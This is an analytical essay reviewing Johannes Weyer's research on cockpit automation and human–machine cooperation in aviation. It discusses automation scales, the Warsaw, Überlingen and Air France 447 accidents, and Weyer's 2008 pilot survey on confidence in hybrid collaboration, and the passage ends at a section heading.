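# Johannes Weyer's research on cockpit automation and human–machine interaction in aviation

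## The automated cockpit and Weyer's concept of the hybrid system

Johannes Weyer is a German sociologist of technology who became a professor at TU Dortmund in 2002. He studies how people and machines share work in highly automated transport, and how organisations and governments can steer such complex systems. He has regularly used civil aviation as a case since the 1990s, because airlines put computers between operator and machine well before carmakers did.

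A 1997 article in the *Zeitschrift für Soziologie* deals with the risks of "automation work", the job of running a highly automated airliner. Papers on collision avoidance followed. Weyer and Reineke (2005), in *Creating Order in Hybrid Systems*, examined a mid-air collision over southern Germany, and a 2006 article treated the same accident as a problem of governance. The journal article *Autonomie und Kontrolle* (2007) and Weyer (2008), in *Management hochautomatisierter hybrider Systeme*, turned to work in the cockpit. In the summer of 2008 Weyer surveyed airline pilots online, and the results appeared in the working paper *Can pilots still fly?* (2015) and in a 2016 journal article. The fullest account is Weyer (2017), in *Digitale Transformation und öffentliche Sicherheit*, written for a research forum on public security at the Free University of Berlin. Weyer assembled it from older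 texts, several of them co-written, and revised them so often that he no longer promises, in the preface, to trace every passage to its origin.

### A computer in both directions

In older airliners, mechanical and hydraulic links carried the pilot's movements to the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The Airbus A320, in service from 1988, replaced these links with fly-by-wire, in which a computer checks the pilot's inputs before moving the control surfaces. In *Vermenschlichung der Technik?*, Weyer (2022) describes how the onboard computer receives a command, calculates suitable values, passes these on, and keeps the aircraft from exceeding set limits. If a pilot pulls the stick all the way back, for instance, the computer normally raises the nose only as far as it can without stalling the wing.

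Computers also process the data that the aircraft's systems send back to the pilot, who sees the result on a screen. A pilot checking whether the aircraft has done what it should must therefore rely largely on displays that computers have prepared. Weyer grants that this arrangement makes flying safer and more comfortable, but adds that it can create new kinds of risk.

Fly-by-wire limits keep an aircraft flyable, but they do not control where it flies. In the 2022 paper, Weyer writes that a pilot can hardly crash an Airbus on purpose, then takes this back in a footnote, citing the Germanwings crash of March 2015 as proof that there are ways round the safeguards. The co-pilot of that aircraft did not need to defeat the flight limits. He set the autopilot to descend, and the aircraft flew normally into a mountain.

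Early airline crews had up to five people, according to Kranich and colleagues. As computers took over more tasks, crews shrank to today's two pilots, whose role has moved from direct manual control towards supervising systems.

### Who does what

Weyer borrows a scale from the German engineering psychologists Klaus-Peter Timpe and Harald Kolrep to describe the division of work in more detail. It breaks a decision into four steps: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one, and carrying it out. The scale has ten levels, of which Weyer prints six.

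| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Carrying out | The computer's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human | Offers no support |
| 2 Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both | Offers a complete set of options |
| 5 Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer | Carries out a proposal if the human confirms it |
| 6 Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer | Carries out a proposal unless the human vetoes it |
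| 8 Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer | Reports what it has done only on request |
| 10 Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer | Acts alone and ignores the human |

Suppose two airliners are converging at the same altitude and one of them has to climb. At level 1, the crew notices the other aircraft, considers the options (climb, descend, turn), chooses to climb and flies the maneuver. At level 5, the crew and the computer both monitor the traffic and generate options, but the pilot chooses, and the computer flies the climb once the pilot has confirmed it. At level 6, the computer helps choose and starts the climb itself unless the pilot objects. At level 10, the computer detects the traffic, generates the options, chooses the climb and flies it, regardless of what the crew wants.

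The step from level 5 to level 6 is a large one for a busy or distracted pilot, although it looks small in the table. If the pilot does nothing, the aircraft flies straight on at level 5 but climbs at level 6.

The row for level 2 is inconsistent. The human alone generates the options, but according to the row's description, the computer offers a complete set of them. The allocation of tasks matches a scale that Mica Endsley and David Kaber published in 1999, while the descriptions match an older one by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, so the mismatch probably comes from combining the two. It doesn't affect the middle levels, where people and machines both contribute, which matter most for Weyer.

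Weyer argues that at those levels one can hardly say any more whether the pilot, the autopilot or both together are flying the aircraft. This is true for a passenger but less so for an accident investigator with a flight data recorder, and Weyer's own later driving-simulator experiments depend on logging the human's and the machine's actions separately. The claim is better read as a description of how the situation looks to people at the time, sometimes including the pilots.

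### Hybrid, automatic, autonomous

Weyer and Reineke use the term "hybrid system" for a socio-technical system that "consists of human and non-human decision makers". The 2008 paper describes people and partly autonomous technology making decisions jointly, and the 2017 report adds that the distribution of agency between them can vary in degree and reach. An aircraft at level 1 of the scale is not a hybrid system because no machine makes decisions, and neither is one at level 10, because no person does.

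Weyer has not always used the term this narrowly. In the 2022 paper, Weyer lists "hybrid" beside "socio-technical" and "distributed" as names for any system in which people and devices work together, gives a telephone call as the example, and dates the phenomenon to the beginnings of civilisation. The narrower sense is more useful, because under the broad one nearly every tool makes a hybrid system and the word no longer identifies what was new about the A320.

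Weyer defined autonomous technology in 2017 as technology that runs on algorithms and serves defined goals, such as avoiding an accident. It operates in natural surroundings, among people and other machines. Even in complex situations, it makes its own decisions, which Weyer describes as selecting among several available alternatives, and adapts them to the circumstances, often in coordination with others. Its behaviour leads people to respond to it as they would to a person and to credit it with agency.

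An autopilot illustrates the difference between automatic and autonomous systems. An automatic system holds the altitude the pilot has set, whereas an autonomous one can climb or descend depending on the situation.

This distinction needs to be more precise, because an altitude hold also responds to its situation. It raises the nose if a gust pushes the aircraft down and lowers it if the aircraft drifts up. But it cannot pick a different altitude; it only corrects deviations from the one the pilot has set. A collision-avoidance system has to select a course of action, since either climbing or descending might achieve its goal. The distinction is therefore between correcting towards a set value and selecting among courses of action, and both kinds of device can be fully programmed.

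The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an onboard device that gives pilots instructions to climb or descend to avoid other aircraft. Weyer classes it as both an autonomous agent system and an assistance system. It is autonomous because the units on the two aircraft coordinate the avoidance manoeuvres without human involvement. It is an assistance system because pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves and can depart from the instruction, as one crew did before the collision over Überlingen in 2002.

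None of the six rows in the table describes this. From level 5 upwards the computer carries out the action, and the human loses the choice only at higher levels. TCAS reverses this order because the machine selects the manoeuvre and the human flies it. The example in the 2017 report, an autonomous system that reacts to a TCAS warning by climbing or descending, fits a TCAS linked to an autopilot better than the device as Weyer describes it. Weyer notes that the early plans included such a link but that cost prevented it. Airbus has since developed an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre. TCAS is therefore autonomous in selecting the manoeuvre but not in carrying it out, and the four columns of the scale capture this better than a plain division of machines into automatic and autonomous ones.

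### Autonomy in the eye of the observer

Weyer treats autonomy as something people ascribe to a machine based on its behavior, rather than a property an engineer could simply measure. He writes that there is no absolute standard for it.

The idea has two sources. The French sociologist Bruno Latour had demanded that social theory treat human and non-human participants symmetrically. In 2002, the German sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer proposed a more graded view. As Weyer and Reineke summarise it, their scheme has three levels of agency: causality, the ability to bring about a change; contingency, the ability to act otherwise; and intentionality, the ability to control one's behaviour and give it meaning. A dishwasher reaches the first level, and the autopilot of a modern aircraft reaches the second because it can choose. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer declined to rule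 on intentionality. They argued that even among humans, observers or the actors themselves mostly read intention into behaviour, so researchers should study who ascribes it to what.

Weyer accepted much of this but not all. In the 2005 paper, he criticizes Latour for writing only about things like key tags and speed bumps, never about devices that make choices. He also objects that Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer offered no standard for telling desirable hybrid systems from dangerous ones and did not model what happens when people and technical agents interact.

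To fill that gap, Weyer and Robin Fink built SimHybS, a driving simulator in which a person and an assistance system steer a car on a computer screen together. Participants had to complete laps, keep to the speed limits and avoid accidents, goals that partly conflicted. Each drove seven runs of about two minutes, with the work divided differently from run to run. The system could steer, control the speed, do everything or only warn. Participants gave a bundle of actions the same weight whether they or the system controlled it. Weyer takes this as clear support for the symmetry thesis, but the support seems weaker than that, because a driver may consider steering equally important whoever does it and still regard the assistance system as a tool.

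After each run, the experimenters also asked which goals the system had been pursuing, and the answers varied wildly. Many participants had apparently assumed that because the system controlled some of the actions, it was also responsible for some of the goals, so they dropped goals that were still their own responsibility. Attributing goals to the system therefore affects how people act, because they follow a division of roles that nobody programmed. The experiment used two-minute drives on a screen, so it cannot show how often trained pilots do this, but it would be dangerous in a cockpit.

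Weyer describes machines as making decisions, while conceding that they do only what their programming allows. A parcel drone cannot decide to become a door opener in a hotel, whereas a postman could take a job as a porter tomorrow. Weyer accepts that no machine will set its own goals and that even autonomous technology is, technically, wholly deterministic. But programming leaves some latitude within its limits. A simple device follows the pattern "if A, then B", while an autonomous one may settle on C, because it takes in its surroundings through sensors and works through options instead of following a ready-made plan. To the person next to it, it behaves as if it had intentions. Weyer considers it hair-splitting to ask whether "decides" needs quotation marks, since machines now settle matters that only people used to settle. He thinks sociologists should ask how people and machines act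 together instead of arguing over whether machines can act.

This is sensible as a research programme, but it sidesteps the objection more than it answers it. Weyer's general definition of autonomy requires the ability to depart from routines that someone else has programmed, while the definition of autonomous technology requires only a choice among alternatives. Cockpit systems meet the lower standard. The 2017 reply relies partly on machines that learn from experience, but in 2022 Weyer knew of no learning system in practical use in aviation. He doubted that there would ever be one, because the industry relies on if-then links that it can reproduce every time. That is very nearly the "if A, then B" pattern that was supposed to mark the simpler kind of machine. When TCAS "chooses" a climb, it follows a rule that engineers fixed years in advance. The pilot still experiences the result as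 somebody else's decision, which is enough for the concept of the hybrid system. It is not enough to settle who is responsible for a bad decision, because that question also involves the engineers who fixed the rule.

### Managers rather than fliers

In 2007 Weyer interviewed pilots about the division of roles in the cockpit to prepare for the following year's survey. He reports that they no longer saw themselves as "fliers" but as "managers" of a complex system, with the main task of making sure that everything works correctly. Weyer calls this a labour of guaranteeing and interpreting, in which pilots read the displays, work out what they mean, and do whatever keeps the flight running smoothly.

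"Manager" is milder than some of Weyer's other terms. In the 2008 paper, he describes the pilot as "degraded" to an observer of the machinery, which does not fit someone who constantly interprets and intervenes. His summary of the interviews does not give the number of participants, so it shows how pilots described the job but not how common that view was. The make of aircraft may also have influenced their answers. Weyer recalls that, in personal conversation, pilots always stressed that they still actively flew a Boeing, and enjoyed it, but felt that the onboard computer was flying them in an Airbus.

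Weyer concludes from the interviews that the pilot's position as manager is contradictory. Designers keep narrowing what pilots may do, yet everyone still expects pilots to step in when something goes wrong and find a solution fast, using skills they seldom need or get to practise on a normal flight.

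## Conflicts of authority and loss of skill in three accidents

When automation fails a crew, the pilots may be unsure whether they or a machine should decide, or they may no longer fly well enough to take over. Discussions of cockpit automation, sometimes including Weyer's, often treat these as one problem, but they need different remedies. More hand-flying would not help a crew resolve two contradictory orders, and a clear chain of command would be of little use to a pilot who can't recognise a stall.

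### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. One of the two pilots and one passenger died. Weyer writes briefly in the 2017 report that an automatic safety mechanism built in by Airbus blocked the brakes in conditions the designers had not foreseen, so the pilots could not slow the aircraft in the usual way. In his view, this prevented the flexible response that well-trained pilots are capable of.

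The official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) confirms that there was a lock on the spoilers and thrust reversers. The A320's spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to destroy lift, would extend only if both main landing-gear legs carried weight or the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers needed weight on both legs. The crew could not override these conditions. Because the pilot had banked into a crosswind, the right wheels touched down first, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The spoilers and reversers started to work only after the left wheels touched down, nine seconds and 755 metres later. The wheel brakes, which depended on a separate wheel-speed condition, took hold about four seconds after that. The investigators calculated that the aircraft needed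 roughly 310 metres more runway to stop, so the delay may well have decided the outcome.

They nevertheless named the crew's decisions as the cause and the aircraft's design as a contributing factor. The pilots had added 20 knots to their approach speed because of reported windshear and had accepted a tailwind well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit. They continued the landing when they could still have climbed away for another attempt. The computer correctly registered too little weight on the left landing gear, while the pilots wrongly believed that both sides were down. Such locks guard against accidents like the one in 1991, when a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand and all 223 people on board died.

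The Warsaw accident therefore involved a real conflict of authority, which the designers had settled in advance by giving the machine priority. It is weaker evidence for Weyer's suggestion that the mechanism made a flexible response impossible, because the lock did not prevent the crew from abandoning the landing.

### Fifty seconds over Überlingen

In the collision over Überlingen, the crews had no common rule about which instruction took priority. A TCAS unit queries the transponders of nearby aircraft (radio devices that report data such as altitude) and estimates the time until the aircraft meet. If the time is short, it issues a "traffic advisory", which alerts the crew to the other aircraft. Some seconds later it may issue a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. The two aircraft's units coordinate these instructions so that one crew climbs and the other descends.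 A pilot who does the opposite of the instruction therefore makes the other crew's instruction unsafe too. In 2002 controllers did not receive these advisories automatically and relied on pilots to report them by radio.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet under Zurich air traffic control. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's federal air accident investigation agency.

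| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly because of crossing traffic |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; in the same second, the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the climb instruction; the instructor in command answers that the controller is guiding them down |
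| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster, but it continues to descend |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The controller began speaking seven seconds before TCAS instructed the Russian crew to climb, according to both the BFU's timeline and the annex to Weyer and Reineke's 2005 paper. The paper's main text, however, says that TCAS had already generated its instructions when the controller spoke. The crew had in fact begun to carry out the controller's order, and then had to decide whether to reverse the manoeuvre because a device contradicted a human being. That was probably harder than choosing between two simultaneous commands.

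Authority inside the Tupolev was also unclear. The airline's documents named the pilot in the left seat as commander, but the Russian aviation ministry's named the instructor in the right seat. The BFU concluded that the instructor was in command. Weyer and Reineke describe a dispute in which the instructor wanted to obey the controller and the pilot at the controls insisted on TCAS. In the BFU's chronology, however, it was a copilot sitting behind them, with no official function on the flight, who twice drew attention to the climb instruction. The pilot at the controls did pull back briefly, which stopped the descent from steepening, but he pushed forward again after the controller's second order.

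The controller then made matters worse by telling the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, to the right, when the Boeing was actually on their left. The crew could reasonably have wondered whether there was another aircraft that TCAS did not show.

### Whom to obey

According to Weyer and Reineke, American practice was to follow TCAS and disregard the controller, because TCAS issues instructions only after air traffic control has failed, and the controller doesn't know what those instructions are. Russian practice gave the controller priority, because controllers could see the whole airspace, while TCAS had no backup and could miss aircraft without suitable equipment. Weyer and Reineke base their account of the Russian procedures on a single source and admit that they could not establish its reliability.

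Weyer wrote in 2008 that the Russian approach agreed with the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards. The rules were less clear than this suggests. The BFU found the regulations on collision avoidance "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory" and listed this among the systemic causes of the accident. When rules contradict each other, complying with one passage does not show that a crew followed the prescribed procedure.

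In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft almost collided off the Japanese coast after one crew followed a controller's mistaken order to descend instead of the TCAS instruction to climb. The pilots avoided a collision at the last moment, but about a hundred people were hurt. A difference between Russian and American safety cultures cannot explain this case.

### The failures at Skyguide

The pilots faced this conflict because the Swiss air navigation service, Skyguide, had noticed the two aircraft too late. One controller was on duty while a colleague rested. Staff had adopted this arrangement when three controllers worked the night shift and kept it after the number fell to two. According to the BFU, management had for years tolerated controllers working alone.

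Maintenance that night had removed the optical display of the system that warns controllers of impending conflicts, and the Zurich controller on duty did not know this. He was also guiding a third aircraft towards Friedrichshafen, moving between two workstations and two radio frequencies. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't phone Zurich because the lines were down. The Zurich controller missed an acoustic warning and did not properly take in the Boeing crew's report of its descent. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Skyguide accepted that it had not properly run its controller training and safety management.

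Weyer takes account of organisational failures at Skyguide and, above all, in how the international authorities had organised the airspace, and he does not blame the accident on two confused pilots or one careless controller.

### Two systems, or no rule of precedence?

Weyer's main inference is that the crew was left with a different kind of decision. Before TCAS, a pilot had to judge whether another aircraft was on a collision course, which Weyer calls a first-order decision. Pilots now have two unconnected safety systems: air traffic control, which is centralised, and TCAS, which relies on decentralised self-coordination between aircraft. Deciding which one to trust is a second-order decision. Weyer sees a paradox in this, because automation that was supposed to relieve people of decisions returns decisions to them at a point where the uncertainty is greater.

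The Überlingen figures support part of this. If neither aircraft had carried TCAS, the Tupolev would have descended on the controller's order while the Boeing stayed at 36,000 feet. When they collided, the Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below that height, so the two would probably have missed each other, though without the prescribed separation. If both crews had followed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended. Either system alone would probably have prevented the collision, which resulted from their incompatible orders.

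A worldwide rule that TCAS takes precedence would have sent the Tupolev up and left air traffic control in place for everything else, so the accident does not show that one of the two systems should be removed. Weyer and Reineke write that one can rely on central control or on decentralised self-organisation, but "you cannot do both at once". However, American airlines were already using both, with a rule about which took precedence.

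The ranking has to favour TCAS, however. If every crew had followed the Russian rule and obeyed the controller whenever his orders conflicted with TCAS, both aircraft would still have descended. The Boeing would have followed its TCAS instruction because the Zurich controller had given it no order to the contrary. A rule in favour of the controller works only if the controller addresses both aircraft, or if pilots ignore TCAS altogether. Giving TCAS priority avoids this problem because the TCAS units on the two aircraft have already coordinated their instructions.

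The missing rule therefore seems to have been the more immediate fault, and its absence left the crew with the second-order decision. Weyer's point still holds in a narrower form, because even when a rule shifts the decision to the people who write the procedures, pilots have to follow it within seconds, sometimes against a lifelong habit of obeying controllers. The BFU records that the instructor had received TCAS training in December 2000, but that none of the Tupolev crew had practised full flight scenarios in a simulator as part of their training.

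TCAS also had a technical weakness. It was supposed to reverse its instructions if one aircraft did the opposite of what they required, but it failed to do so, and Weyer and Reineke could not explain why. Engineers later traced the failure to the software version then in use, which did not reverse instructions when both aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height. Giving TCAS precedence would have saved these two aircraft, but it would not have fixed this weakness.

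### The argument from lost practice

A crew may have undisputed authority and still be unable to use it. The argument that automation causes this runs as follows:

1. Automation does most of the routine flying.
2. Pilots therefore get less practice at flying by hand and at working out for themselves what the aircraft is doing.
3. Skills that people do not practise decline.
4. Pilots must still take over when the automation fails or reaches its limits.
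5. They are therefore least practised when they most need the skill.

Weyer saw this contradiction in the pilot's role as manager, but the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described it much earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial process control. She pointed out that operators take over from an automatic system when something has gone wrong, and so need to be more skilled than usual. She distinguished manual skill from the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault, and argued that both depend on regular use. She also observed that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had earlier run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

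The argument is sound as far as it goes, but how much skill pilots lose, and of which kind, is an empirical question. "Least practised" is a comparison, and a pilot might lose some precision on the controls and still be good enough for an emergency. Simulator training can also replace some of the practice that ordinary flights no longer provide.

### Air France 447

On 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. Over the Atlantic, ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected. While the captain was resting, one of the two copilots took over manually and kept pulling the nose up until the aircraft stalled, which means the wings met the air at so steep an angle that the flow separated from them and they lost most of their lift. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes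 after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

Weyer attributes the crash mainly to poor communication and inadequate training. The captain had gone to rest without agreeing on a plan for crossing the storm or making clear who would take over his role. Pilots trained for stalls near the ground but not at cruising altitude. The crew also relied on the onboard computer to keep the aircraft within safe limits, apparently without noticing that it had switched to a mode with fewer protections. A retired Lufthansa captain who had flown the A330 told Weyer's team that the crew could have handled the situation by flying straight ahead by hand for two minutes.

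Before investigators recovered the flight recorders, the press suggested that the automation had left the pilots with an unstable aircraft and an impossible task. Weyer calls this interpretation plainly untenable. Yet he also concludes that the ability to fly manually for a while has evidently been lost. That loss and the mistaken trust in the computer's protections make automation an indirect cause, so his account supports the automation explanation more than his verdict suggests.

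The French accident investigation agency, the BEA, agreed with much of this in its final report of 2012. It criticised the lack of training in manual handling at high altitude and described how teamwork broke down after the autopilot disconnected. It also found that the second copilot briefly took control and that his colleague took it back without announcing it, so the crash also involved a conflict of authority between two humans. But the BEA gave more weight than Weyer to what the cockpit showed the pilots, and two of its findings on this fit his interpretation especially poorly.

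The stall warning first sounded briefly and then continuously for 54 seconds. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings of the wing's angle to the airflow as invalid, and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still deeply stalled. Later, when the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The wrong action could silence it. This cannot excuse the crew's failure to acknowledge the warning aloud during the first 54 seconds, but it helps to explain why they did not work out the problem afterwards.

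The other concerns the displays. The flight director, a pair of bars showing the pilot which way to steer, disappeared and came back several times, and at some of these moments it directed the pilot to raise the nose. The BEA thought this might have reassured him that he was doing the right thing. The cockpit displays also gave no clear message that the airspeed readings were inconsistent. Weyer criticizes the crew for not reading the wing's angle to the airflow and the speed from the main display, but the A330's display did not show that angle, and the speed readings had become unreliable early in the emergency. The BEA asked regulators to consider requiring an indicator for the angle.

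Weyer is right that the crew could have saved the aircraft, but he goes too far in treating this as a refutation of the automation explanation. The investigators' findings support a more moderate version, in which weak training left the pilots dependent on displays that misled them at a critical moment.

### What happens to unused skills

Weyer's counterexample to Air France 447 is Chesley Sullenberger, who landed a crippled A320 on the Hudson River in January 2009. Weyer credits that success to a lifetime of mental preparation. But two crews are too few to show whether airline pilots in general have lost their skills, and simulator studies give a better basis.

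In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied the amount of automation and graded how the pilots handled routine and unusual situations. The pilots' skills in scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand held up fairly well, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight: keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who reported letting their minds wander while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

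This fits Air France 447 quite well, because the crew's biggest failure was not working out what was wrong. It also makes Weyer's explanation look too narrow. If pilots can still hold an aircraft steady but are slow to realise what is wrong with it, a few more minutes of hand-flying per trip will not be enough. The sample was small, though, and the 747 pilots may have been relying on the older experience that Bainbridge described.

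*Flying the Needles* (2016), a larger German study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hörmann, was less reassuring about manual flying skills. In a simulator, 126 randomly selected airline pilots, grouped by rank and by whether they flew short or long routes, manually flew a landing approach using basic instrument readings. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did.

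The two studies are compatible, since a pilot can fly less precisely than a well-practised colleague and still be safe. The German result also doesn't isolate the effect of automation. Long-haul pilots make only a few landings a month because each flight takes so long, so they would get little practice at approaches even if they flew every one by hand. Automation reduces that practice further, but the comparison between fleets cannot show by how much.

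Weyer also reports complaints from Lufthansa instructors that young trainees spend far too long trying to make the autopilot do what they want when they should switch it off and fly. Even a pilot with good manual skills may not recognise when to take over. Neither simulator study shows whether pilots can recognise that moment, because the experimenters had already decided how much of the flying the pilots would do themselves.

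## What pilots said about working with automation

A pilot who trusts the automation too much may take over too late, while one who trusts it too little may switch off a warning system that could save the aircraft. Weyer defines trust in technology as a willingness to give up control, at least temporarily, and rely on a device to do the job. He draws on the German psychologist Dietrich Manzey's point that reliability itself makes trust hard to get right. When a machine rarely fails, careless monitoring rarely has consequences, so operators seldom find out they have become careless.

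The more pessimistic loss-of-control thesis holds that more automation makes a system too complex and opaque for its human operators to control. Weyer found this plausible at first, since operators who cannot follow a machine's decisions may drop out of the control loop. He then tested it by asking pilots and drivers about their experience.

### Complexity in the machine and in the head

Weyer borrows the American organisational psychologist Karl Weick's distinction between "technology on the floor" and "technology in the head". The first is objective complexity, in which parts of the system interact in ways that make its behaviour hard to predict. The second is the operators' mental model of the system, which can differ considerably from what the system is doing.

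Two pilots in identical aircraft face the same objective complexity, but poor training or stress may make it far more confusing for one of them. Weyer concludes that better training and less time pressure could reduce perceived complexity, which isn't necessarily a property of the machine.

The distinction also limits what a survey can show, because the loss-of-control thesis is about whether people can control the system, and a questionnaire only measures whether they feel they can. The two may differ greatly, as they did for the Air France 447 crew, who apparently relied on protections that the computer had already disabled.

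### The 2008 questionnaire

Weyer's team put the questionnaire online in the summer of 2008, after the previous year's interviews. The German pilots' union, Vereinigung Cockpit, and a research network for airline pilot training distributed it. The team received 278 responses, of which 199 were usable.

The respondents were 40 years old on average and had flown about 7,250 hours. Roughly half were captains, and only 11 were women. About 77% worked for Lufthansa or Eurowings. Regional jets were the largest group of aircraft (39%), ahead of Boeing (29%) and Airbus (27%), a distribution Weyer had not expected.

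He wanted to explain differences in what he called confidence in hybrid collaboration, meaning trust in people and automation flying the aircraft together. He had five hypotheses:

1. Pilots who perceive more symmetry, in the sense that they see the automation as an equal partner, have more confidence.
2. Pilots who insist more strongly on ultimate authority, the human's right to the last word, have less confidence.
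3. Pilots who perceive a greater change in the roles of human and machine have more confidence.
4. Pilots who perceive more complexity have less confidence.
5. Boeing pilots have more confidence than other pilots.

The fourth hypothesis is closest to the loss-of-control thesis. If complexity overwhelms pilots, those who find their aircraft most complex should have the least confidence in working with it.

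### What went with confidence

Weyer used a regression covering 185 pilots to test the hypotheses. It estimated how strongly each factor was associated with confidence when the other factors were held constant.

| Factor | Coefficient | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived symmetry | .232 | Yes |
| Ultimate authority | −.082 | No |
| Perceived role change | .372 | Yes |
| Perceived complexity | −.029 | No |
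| Flying a Boeing | −.095 | No |
| Flying long-haul | −.160 | Yes |
| Age | .096 | No |

The coefficient of .232 for perceived symmetry means that if two pilots are alike on every other factor in the table, and one scores a standard deviation higher on perceived symmetry, that pilot's confidence tends to be about a quarter of a standard deviation higher. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a pilot's score and the average. A negative coefficient means that the higher-scoring pilot's confidence tends to be lower. "Significant" means that a coefficient this far from zero would rarely arise by chance if there were no relationship. These results don't show which factor causes which.

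Together, the seven factors explain about 31% of the differences in confidence between pilots (adjusted R² = .312), which is respectable for a survey of attitudes.

The data supported the first and third hypotheses but not the others. In *Confidence in hybrid collaboration*, Weyer (2016) describes the complexity result as the most unexpected. Pilots who found their aircraft complex were about as confident as those who did not.

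The average confidence score was 4.37 on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 6 (fully agree), well above the midpoint of 3.5. Perceived symmetry averaged 3.54, so pilots were almost evenly divided on whether the automation was an equal partner. They were nearly unanimous on ultimate authority, with an average of 5.75.

Weyer's team asked some pilots whether insisting on the last word conflicted with accepting a machine as a partner, and the pilots said it didn't. They claimed the right to make the final decision but were willing to waive it for a while to work with the automation on equal terms. Captains do something similar when they let a first officer fly the approach. That arrangement works because captains usually leave the first officer in control, although they can take over at any moment.

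This explanation is convincing, but the regression adds little to it. Weyer considers the second hypothesis refuted because the demand for ultimate authority was not associated with lower confidence. But nearly all the pilots made that demand, so the survey included too few who were happy to let the machine overrule them to show how such pilots feel about automation.

### Six statements about the job

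The bigger problem is that none of the six statements Weyer used to measure confidence mentions trust or confidence. One is, in translation, "Pilots are increasingly becoming system managers." Another is that a pilot today feels unprotected without the technical support systems. The other four are that flying now consists mostly of routines, that pilots monitor the system and step in only when something goes wrong, that they programme the flight computer more than they steer, and that they are increasingly turning into machine operators.

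Pilots could agree with all six statements whether they trusted the automation or loathed it and thought it had ruined the profession. The statement about feeling unprotected seems to measure dependence, which differs from trust and is arguably more worrying. The average of 4.37 is good evidence that pilots saw their work as supervising a system, as the 2007 interviews had suggested, but poor evidence that they were happy about this.

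Weyer checked whether the six statements belong together using Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far the answers to a set of questions rise and fall together. The result was .685, just below the .7 that researchers commonly look for. He calls this satisfactory, and for an exploratory survey it probably is. But the check can only show that the statements measure something in common, not that they measure confidence.

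This matters most for the strongest result in the table, Weyer's finding that pilots who perceived a greater change of roles had more confidence. Several of the "confidence" statements are themselves about the pilot's changed role, and two contain the word "increasingly". Pilots who think the job has changed a lot will tend to agree with them for that reason alone. Part of the coefficient of .372 therefore probably comes from how the questions are worded. It is hard to say how much, because the 2017 report prints the confidence statements but not the four statements on role change.

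The link with perceived symmetry has less of this problem, and I would not dismiss it.

Pilots who saw the automation as an equal partner were also more likely to describe their job as supervision.

If the six statements mostly record how pilots describe their job, the lack of a link with complexity is also weak evidence about trust, and so gives little reason to reject the loss-of-control thesis.

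### Regional jets, Airbus and age

Pilots of regional jets had clearly higher confidence scores than Airbus and Boeing pilots, whose scores did not differ from each other. Weyer suggests that regional pilots get more practice working with the automation because they take off and land more often. The lower scores of long-haul pilots fit this explanation.

Details in Weyer's report point to two other explanations. Newer models had replaced older regional jets only in the preceding few years, whereas Airbus and Boeing pilots had been flying highly automated aircraft for decades. Regional pilots had therefore seen their job change recently, which would make them more likely to agree that pilots are "increasingly" becoming managers. Pilots also told Weyer's team that the automation in regional jets intervened less deeply, which may be why regional pilots expressed the most confidence. Eurowings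 mainly flew regional jets at the time, so the difference could also partly reflect the airline.

Airbus pilots found their aircraft more complex than other pilots did, especially in the youngest age group, while middle-aged Boeing pilots reported less complexity than others of their age. Weyer infers that people and automation work together better on Boeing aircraft. That is a lot to conclude from a sample divided into three age groups and by aircraft type, particularly when confidence was the same for both manufacturers.

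The 2017 report contradicts itself on age. It first gives a significant correlation of .192 between age and perceived complexity, and explains that older pilots have seen more automation failures and remember the change to computerised aircraft. Two pages later it says there is no such correlation. The first statement is more credible because it comes with a figure. Weyer calls the relationship strong, but a correlation of .192 means age accounts for less than 4% of the variance in perceived complexity.

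### Who answered, and when

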